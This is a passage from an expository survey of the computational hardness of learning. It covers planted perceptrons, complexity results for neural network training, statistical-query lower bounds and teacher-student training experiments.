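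With a single example, the problem becomes number partitioning: splitting n random numbers into two groups with nearly equal sums. A typical list has a split with a difference of about 2^(−n)·√n. Karmarkar and Karp's 1982 method achieves 2^(−O(log² n)), and no known polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a difference that shrinks faster. Under a stronger lattice assumption, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan show that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve 2^(−(log n)^(3+ε)).

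The proof for symmetric perceptrons requires the number of weights to be at least a large power of the number of examples, so it does not cover the case where the two are proportional, in which the thresholds of 0.784 and 0.833 arise. It is an open question whether the hardness of lattice problems also implies hardness for the ordinary binary perceptron.

### Planted rules and random labels

Fitting coin-flip labels has nothing to do with prediction. Even weights that fit every example are right on only half of all fresh ones. The theorem about consistent hypotheses does not contradict this, because it needs more data. There are 2ⁿ binary perceptrons, and with 0.8n examples the theorem guarantees only that the error is below about 87%. With many more examples than weights, every perceptron gets about half of the labels wrong, so approximate ERM becomes trivial. The hard problem is memorising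 a small random dataset exactly. (Large neural networks can fit random labels too.)

In sparse regression, by contrast, the labels come from a hidden rule, the vector θ*, and finding that rule is the purpose of fitting. Researchers call such a rule planted. A binary perceptron has a planted version too, in which hidden weights w* produce the labels. At least one solution then exists at every ratio. If a perceptron agrees with w* on a fraction a of the weights, let r = 2a − 1. Its error on fresh Gaussian inputs is

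arccos(r)/π

so agreement on 95% of the weights gives r = 0.9 and an error of about 14%.

Malatesta and colleagues describe four ranges for the planted problem:

| Examples per weight | Perfect fits | What known fast algorithms find |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.154 | Many, some in a large connected region | A perfect fit, but not the planted rule |
| 1.154 to 1.249 | The planted rule and isolated solutions | No perfect fit |
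| 1.249 to 1.492 | Only the planted rule | No perfect fit |
| Above 1.492 | Only the planted rule | The planted rule |

With random labels, each new example makes a perfect fit harder to find, until none exists. When a planted rule generates the labels, extra examples also carry information about the rule, and with enough of them a fast algorithm can recover it. For 10,000 weights, fitting is hard between about 11,500 and 14,900 examples, and easy with fewer or more.

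Within the hard range, a good predictor can be easier to find than a perfect fit. Malatesta and colleagues ran a message-passing algorithm that accepts some training errors. It found weights that predicted fresh labels well, even at ratios where the same kind of algorithm could not find a perfect fit. Their calculations also indicate that such weights predict better than typical isolated ones. Exact ERM is the wrong goal here because it rules out solutions that are easier to find and nearly as useful.

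The requirement that the weights be 1 or −1 also matters less for prediction than for fitting. At any ratio, linear programming finds a halfspace with real weights that fits the planted labels, and its error is as small as desired if the number of examples is a large enough multiple of n.

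## Neural networks: training hardness, limits of gradient methods and experiments

Fitting a single perceptron with binary weights can be hard, and a neural network combines many such units. Training even a tiny network is NP-hard in the worst case. Yet engineers routinely fit networks with billions of weights, using methods that do little more than follow the slope of the loss downhill. These facts are compatible mainly because the hardness theorems concern small networks and difficult datasets, while engineers can make their networks as large as they like. Whether such a network also predicts well depends on the data source.

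### Three units are enough

In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest (1988) studied a network with n inputs, two hidden units and one output unit, where each unit is a halfspace. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights and thresholds fit a given set of examples. If the output unit gives 1 only when both hidden units do, the network is an intersection of two halfspaces, and deciding whether any such intersection fits the examples is also NP-hard.

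Training is still hard when ReLUs replace the halfspaces. In *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026) cite a 2021 proof by Goel and colleagues that training ReLU networks is NP-hard even with no hidden units.

If the weights can be any real numbers, training may not even be in NP. The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution. For example, the system

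x² + y² ≤ 1 and y² ≥ 2x² − 1

has the solution x = y = 0. The class ∃ℝ contains every problem that reduces to this one in polynomial time. It includes NP, and most complexity theorists believe that it is larger. A problem in NP needs short certificates, and a real solution may not provide one. The equation x² = 2 has a solution, but nobody can write out all its digits.

Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) proved in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* that training is as hard as any problem in the class ∃ℝ. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), Zhang had proved this in 1992 for networks with some weights fixed in advance. The compendium also notes that exact training might be undecidable with non-algebraic activation functions.

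In the 2021 proof, the difficulty comes from letting an adversary choose which connections exist in a network of linear units. The same datasets would be easy to fit if every connection were present. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) proves hardness for fully connected networks with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of ReLUs. Deciding whether such a network can fit a dataset perfectly is ∃ℝ-complete even when the data use only 13 different labels. With one output instead of two, the problem is in NP.

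They also showed that some datasets of whole numbers can be fitted perfectly only if some of the weights are irrational. But they know of no direct consequence of ∃ℝ-hardness for learning from random examples.

### Weights that a computer can store

Computers cannot store irrational weights exactly. *Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) therefore reformulates ERM for networks to require rational weights that together take at most a fixed polynomial number of bits to write down. Under this formulation, a dataset that only irrational weights can fit perfectly has no perfect fit.

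For ReLUs and other piecewise-linear activations, the reformulated problem is NP-complete at any depth. It is in NP because the list of weights is a short certificate, and running the network on every example checks it quickly. The original problem belongs to a class that is probably larger than NP. Training is still hard in the worst case, but for the same reason as graph colouring or satisfiability, and no longer because of infinite precision.

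For deep networks with polynomial activations such as u², even checking the weights is a problem, because the numbers inside the network can become too long to write down. If each of 50 layers squares its input, an input of 3 becomes a number with about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ binary digits. If each layer instead multiplies its input by 3 and applies a ReLU, the result has only 81 binary digits.

Squaring also lets a network multiply, since

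½((x + y)² − x² − y²) = xy

A deep network can carry out any long list of additions and multiplications. Computing a chosen binary digit of the result is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem, such as the valid 3-colourings of a graph. Doron-Arad and Mossel use this to show that training these networks is also #P-hard. If the training problem were in NP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

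Their proof uses an unusual loss function that extracts a single digit of the output, although they also prove a slightly weaker result for the standard hinge loss. The proof also requires exact arithmetic. Real computers round the result of every step, and if each activation is rounded to a fixed number of bits, the problem is in NP again.

### More units than examples

All these theorems need the network to be small compared with the dataset. As Bertschinger and colleagues point out, a network with more hidden units than examples can fit any dataset perfectly, unless the same input appears with two different labels. It is easy to find suitable weights:

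1. Pick a random direction and project every input onto it. Different inputs almost certainly land on different points of a line.
2. Plot each label above its point, and join neighbouring labels with straight segments.
3. Use one ReLU for the first segment and one for each change of slope.

If three inputs land at 0, 1 and 2 and have labels 1, 3 and 2, the function is

1 + 2·max(0, z) − 3·max(0, z − 1)

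where z is the position on the line. In general, m examples need m − 1 hidden units and a constant term. A network with several outputs can use the same hidden units for all of them.

This takes little more time than sorting the examples, and it works for every dataset without contradictory labels, including those in the NP-hardness proofs. Overparameterisation, giving a network more weights than it needs to fit the data, therefore makes ERM easy even when the data are not random. But a network built this way usually predicts poorly, because its output depends on a single random projection of the input.

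Engineers use gradient descent instead, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Bartlett and colleagues conjecture that fitting a network this way is tractable if and only if it has enough weights compared with the number of examples. They describe proofs for a special case called the linear regime. In a very wide network with suitable starting weights, each weight needs to move so little that the outputs are almost linear functions of the changes in the weights. Fitting m examples then means solving m linear equations in far more than m unknowns. If the equations are independent, gradient descent reduces the squared error exponentially fast. Again the data need not be random, although near-duplicate inputs with different labels cause difficulty. Zhao (2026) cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence* that such theorems may explain why wide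 networks converge but not how they learn useful features.

In a well-known experiment, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) showed that a network can fit its training data perfectly without learning to classify new images. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced the labels of its 50,000 training images with random ones. A network with about 1.6 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training images. On new images it was right about 10% of the time, the same as guessing.

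Making the network larger solves the fitting problem, but the standard proof that fitting leads to learning does not apply to a network that can fit any labels.

A smaller enlargement is sometimes enough. Brand and colleagues showed that any constant-size ReLU network in which each hidden unit feeds only one other unit can be trained in polynomial time. We can convert any network to this form by copying its hidden units until each copy has a single outgoing connection. The new network can compute everything the original could, and its size depends only on the original's size. As with 3-term DNF formulas, fitting becomes easier when the hypothesis can come from a larger class. It is an open question whether the original constant-size networks can also be trained in polynomial time.

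*NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that exactly minimising the number of hidden units in an adequate network is NP-hard when the network has two hidden layers, even if it has only one input.

### Learning from averages

Random inputs might still make it easy to learn a target that a small network computes. Some of the strongest evidence against this concerns a family of methods that includes gradient descent. A statistical-query algorithm never handles individual examples. It chooses a function q that assigns each labelled example a number between 0 and 1, and it receives an estimate of the average p of q over the distribution. In the version that Song, Vempala and colleagues (2017) use in *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, the estimate can be wrong by up to

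max(1/t, √(p(1 − p)/t))

This is roughly the error expected from averaging t random examples. For t = 10,000 and p = 1/2, it is 0.005. The algorithm can do unlimited computation between queries.

Gradient descent roughly fits this description, because each step changes the weights using the loss gradient averaged over a batch of examples. The fit is not exact because statistical-query lower bounds allow worst-case errors, while ordinary sampling errors are random.

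Parities are the standard example of a class that these algorithms fail to learn. If the labels are written as 1 and −1 and the inputs are uniform random bit strings, any two different parities are uncorrelated. For any fixed function with values between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all the parities therefore add up to at most 1, so at most a million parities can have a correlation above 0.001 with it.

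A query can reveal information about the target only through such a correlation. If the estimates can be off by 0.001, each query rules out at most a million parities. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ parities, so the algorithm needs around 10²⁴ queries. Small networks can compute parities, so this bound also limits what gradient methods can learn from uniform bit strings.

Gaussian elimination, however, finds the same parity quickly, because it works with individual equations rather than averages. A lower bound for statistical queries therefore rules out one family of methods, not all fast learners. (For parity with noise, nobody knows a fast algorithm of any kind.)

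### Benign inputs with a difficult target

In *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, Shamir (2016) found that neither well-behaved inputs nor a well-behaved target is enough on its own for gradient methods to succeed.

For well-behaved inputs, Shamir considered targets that are periodic in one hidden direction w*, such as cos(2π⟨w*, x⟩) with Gaussian inputs. Suppose we try to learn this target with a function of the same form, cos(2π⟨w, x⟩). If both vectors have length at least 1, the average squared error is almost exactly

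1 − exp(−2π²‖w − w*‖²) − exp(−2π²‖w + w*‖²)

The error is about 3 × 10⁻⁹ below 1 at distance 1 from w*, and about 5 × 10⁻³⁵ below 1 at distance 2. Estimating the error from a million examples gives a sampling error of about 0.001, which is far too large to detect the slope towards w*.

In Shamir's two-dimensional illustration, the only minima of this loss are w* and −w*. Both are perfect solutions, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a bad local minimum. But the surface is nearly flat everywhere else, and in high dimensions a random starting point is almost certain to be on the flat part.

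A larger or different network does not help, since Shamir proved that for any differentiable predictor, the gradient at a given point is nearly the same for almost every direction of w*. For Gaussian inputs, the variation is exponentially small in the smaller of the dimension and ‖w*‖². The theorem also covers many other smooth distributions, including mixtures of Gaussians.

Song and colleagues extended this kind of result to all statistical-query algorithms, for targets that a small network computes exactly. Their target sums a secret half of the n inputs and applies a wave-shaped function to the sum. A network with one hidden layer can compute this target using s√n units, up to logarithmic factors, where s measures how sharply each unit switches on. The inputs can be independent draws from any log-concave distribution with variance 1.

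Two secret halves usually differ in many inputs. Knowing the sum of the inputs they share hardly changes the wave's average, because the remaining inputs spread the total over many periods. The two targets are therefore almost uncorrelated. Song and colleagues proved that an algorithm whose queries are as accurate as an average over roughly s²n examples needs a number of queries exponential in n to do noticeably better than always predicting the same number. The result assumes that, for any given input, a query's value does not change too abruptly with the label, a condition that common training methods meet.

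The theorem does not cover more accurate queries for the same target. It extends to larger batches if the wave is sharper, but computing a sharper wave takes more hidden units.

Song and colleagues also tested the prediction. They used 50,000 training examples with 50, 100 or 200 inputs, from three distributions. The networks had one, two or four hidden layers, each with 4n to 8n units, and they tried several learning rates and batch sizes. Once s√n reached about 5, even the best network did no better than a constant function. With Gaussian inputs, the typical spread of the secret sum roughly equals one period of the wave at this point.

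These results do not rule out other algorithms. But if certain lattice problems are hard, no fast algorithm can learn similar striped targets from slightly noisy labels.

### Benign targets with difficult inputs

Shamir's other result fixes the target network, a sum of several ReLUs clipped to lie between 0 and 1, and lets an adversary choose the input distribution. An algorithm designed for one known target could simply output that target, so a hardness result has to restrict the algorithm. Shamir requires the algorithm to be unaffected by invertible linear transformations of the inputs. Gradient descent has this property if a preprocessing step first makes the inputs uncorrelated and gives them equal variance.

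Let the columns of a matrix W* be the weight vectors of a benign network, and let W be the corresponding matrix for a network that is hard to learn under some distribution D. If the columns of each matrix are linearly independent, some invertible matrix M satisfies W = MᵀW*. Now replace each input x with Mx. The benign network gives Mx the same label that the hard network gives x, because

W*ᵀ(Mx) = (MᵀW*)ᵀx = Wᵀx

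Suppose a linear transformation of the inputs turns a hard network under a distribution D into a benign one under another distribution. An algorithm whose performance is unaffected by linear transformations does equally well on both problems, so if it could learn the benign network under every distribution, it could also learn the hard one under D. Such hard networks exist if random k-SAT is hard to refute. Under that assumption, no efficient algorithm of this kind can learn the benign network under every distribution.

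Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, removed the restriction on the algorithm. They studied the same kind of network, with n inputs and on the order of log² n hidden units, and drew the hidden units' weights at random, either from a Gaussian, uniformly from an interval, or as random signs. Under the same k-SAT assumption, no fast algorithm can learn most of these networks under every input distribution, even to an average squared error of 0.1. They proved a similar result for simple convolutional networks, which apply one small set of random weights to many parts of the input.

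It follows that no property shared by at least 90% of these random networks is enough to make them learnable from arbitrary data. For instance, it is not enough that no two units have similar weights.

The weights are random, and an adversary chooses the inputs after seeing all the weights. The theorem therefore leaves open whether random networks are easy to learn from Gaussian inputs. In Song and colleagues' lower bound, the inputs are benign but the weights have a very special pattern.

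Assumptions about the target network and the input distribution can together be enough to make learning tractable. Both Shamir and Song et al. discuss an algorithm by Janzamin et al. that provably learns networks with one hidden layer. The algorithm needs detailed knowledge of the input distribution, and its running time grows as the hidden units' weight vectors get closer to being linearly dependent. The lower bound of Song et al. implies that statistical-query algorithms cannot avoid this kind of slowdown. In the networks they prove hard to learn, the hidden units all respond to nearly the same sum of inputs, so the units' weight vectors are almost parallel.

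### Training one network to copy another

In 2014, Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir tested the case in which both the inputs and the target are random. They labeled random inputs with a randomly chosen network, now usually called a teacher, and trained other networks, called students, on the results. A student of the teacher's size can fit these data perfectly, since it would do so if it had the teacher's weights. But in their experiment, training worked much better when the student was several times larger than the teacher.

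Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, measured how often student networks find a perfect fit. The teachers had 2 to 16 inputs and one hidden layer of 2 to 16 units. For each combination of sizes tested, they generated ten teachers of each type and trained 50 students per teacher from different random starting weights. The training data were 10,000 Gaussian inputs labeled with the teacher's exact outputs. Each run could take up to four hours and counted as a success if the final loss was below 10⁻¹⁸.

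They compared three main types of teacher:

| Type of teacher | Weight vectors of the hidden units | Output weights |
|---|---|---|
| Maximally dissimilar | As different in direction as possible | Half positive, half negative |
| Standard | Random Gaussian | Random |
| Minimally dissimilar | All within 22.5 degrees of one direction | All positive |

In almost every setting, students matched the maximally dissimilar teachers most often and the minimally dissimilar ones least often. They matched teachers less often as the number of teacher units grew, but more often as the number of inputs grew. Among teachers of the same type and size, some were much harder to match than others. Earlier work by members of the same group had found some teachers that even students twice as wide rarely matched.

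The wave networks of Song and colleagues are an extreme case of units with similar directions, so the theory and the experiments point to a similar source of difficulty.

Sandbrink and colleagues identified two ways in which training fails. In the first, training pushes a ReLU's kink, the point where its output starts to rise from zero, beyond all the data. For example, the largest of 10,000 values from a standard Gaussian is usually just under 4, so a kink at 5 is out of range. The unit is then either zero or linear on every example, and it may never recover. In the second, two student units copy the same teacher unit and leave another teacher unit unmatched.

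The first kind of failure depends on having a finite sample. Sandbrink and colleagues showed that a single unit trained on infinitely many Gaussian examples, with an output weight that is always optimal, reaches the perfect solution from any starting point. In the experiments, they made failures rarer by raising the learning rate of the output weights and lowering that of the hidden units' thresholds. Switching to Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, did not help.

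These success rates use a stricter standard than good prediction. A student with a loss of 10⁻⁶ counts as a failure, although its predictions would be accurate enough for almost any purpose. The rates also exclude runs that produced no result within the time limit, most of which were in the larger settings.

Larger students do better partly because they have many more perfect solutions. For example, if two student units are identical, only the sum of their output weights matters, so one weight can rise while the other falls without changing the output. According to Sandbrink and colleagues, earlier work found that families of perfect solutions outnumber families of other stationary points that arise from such symmetries once the student has about 1.5 times as many hidden units as the teacher.

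*The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) measured the effect on the shape of the loss. The teacher networks had 8 hidden units and the student networks had 8 to 64, with five students per configuration. In a student with 64 units, the loss curved noticeably in only a few directions and was almost flat in the vast majority.

### From single runs to whole classes

A successful training run shows that one algorithm fitted one dataset. A claim that a class is easy to learn covers every target in the class and how the running time grows with the size of the problem, so even many successful runs do not establish it. If gradient descent failed on 1% of targets, an experiment with ten randomly chosen targets would miss all the failures about 90% of the time.

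The hard targets can also have the same form as random teachers. A network with one hidden layer of ReLUs can compute either a random teacher or a wave function, and the inputs can be Gaussian in both cases. Gradient descent can therefore succeed on many random teachers even though the class as a whole is hard for statistical-query algorithms. Success with a larger student proves even less about fitting a small network, because the student's weights do not solve the small network's ERM problem.

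A failed run is equally weak evidence that a problem is hard. Many of Sandbrink and colleagues' student networks failed to fit teacher networks with four hidden units and two inputs, but an algorithm by Arora and colleagues can solve that problem in polynomial time. Each hidden unit divides the examples into those on which it is zero and those on which it is active. The algorithm tries every possible combination of these divisions and the signs of the output weights, because finding the best weights for each combination is a convex problem.

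For a fixed number of units and inputs, the number of possibilities is polynomial in the number of examples. But a line can divide 10,000 points in the plane in about 100 million ways, so four units give about 10³² combinations. No computer could finish this search. Gradient descent has no guarantee of success, but it fits some of these teachers perfectly within hours.
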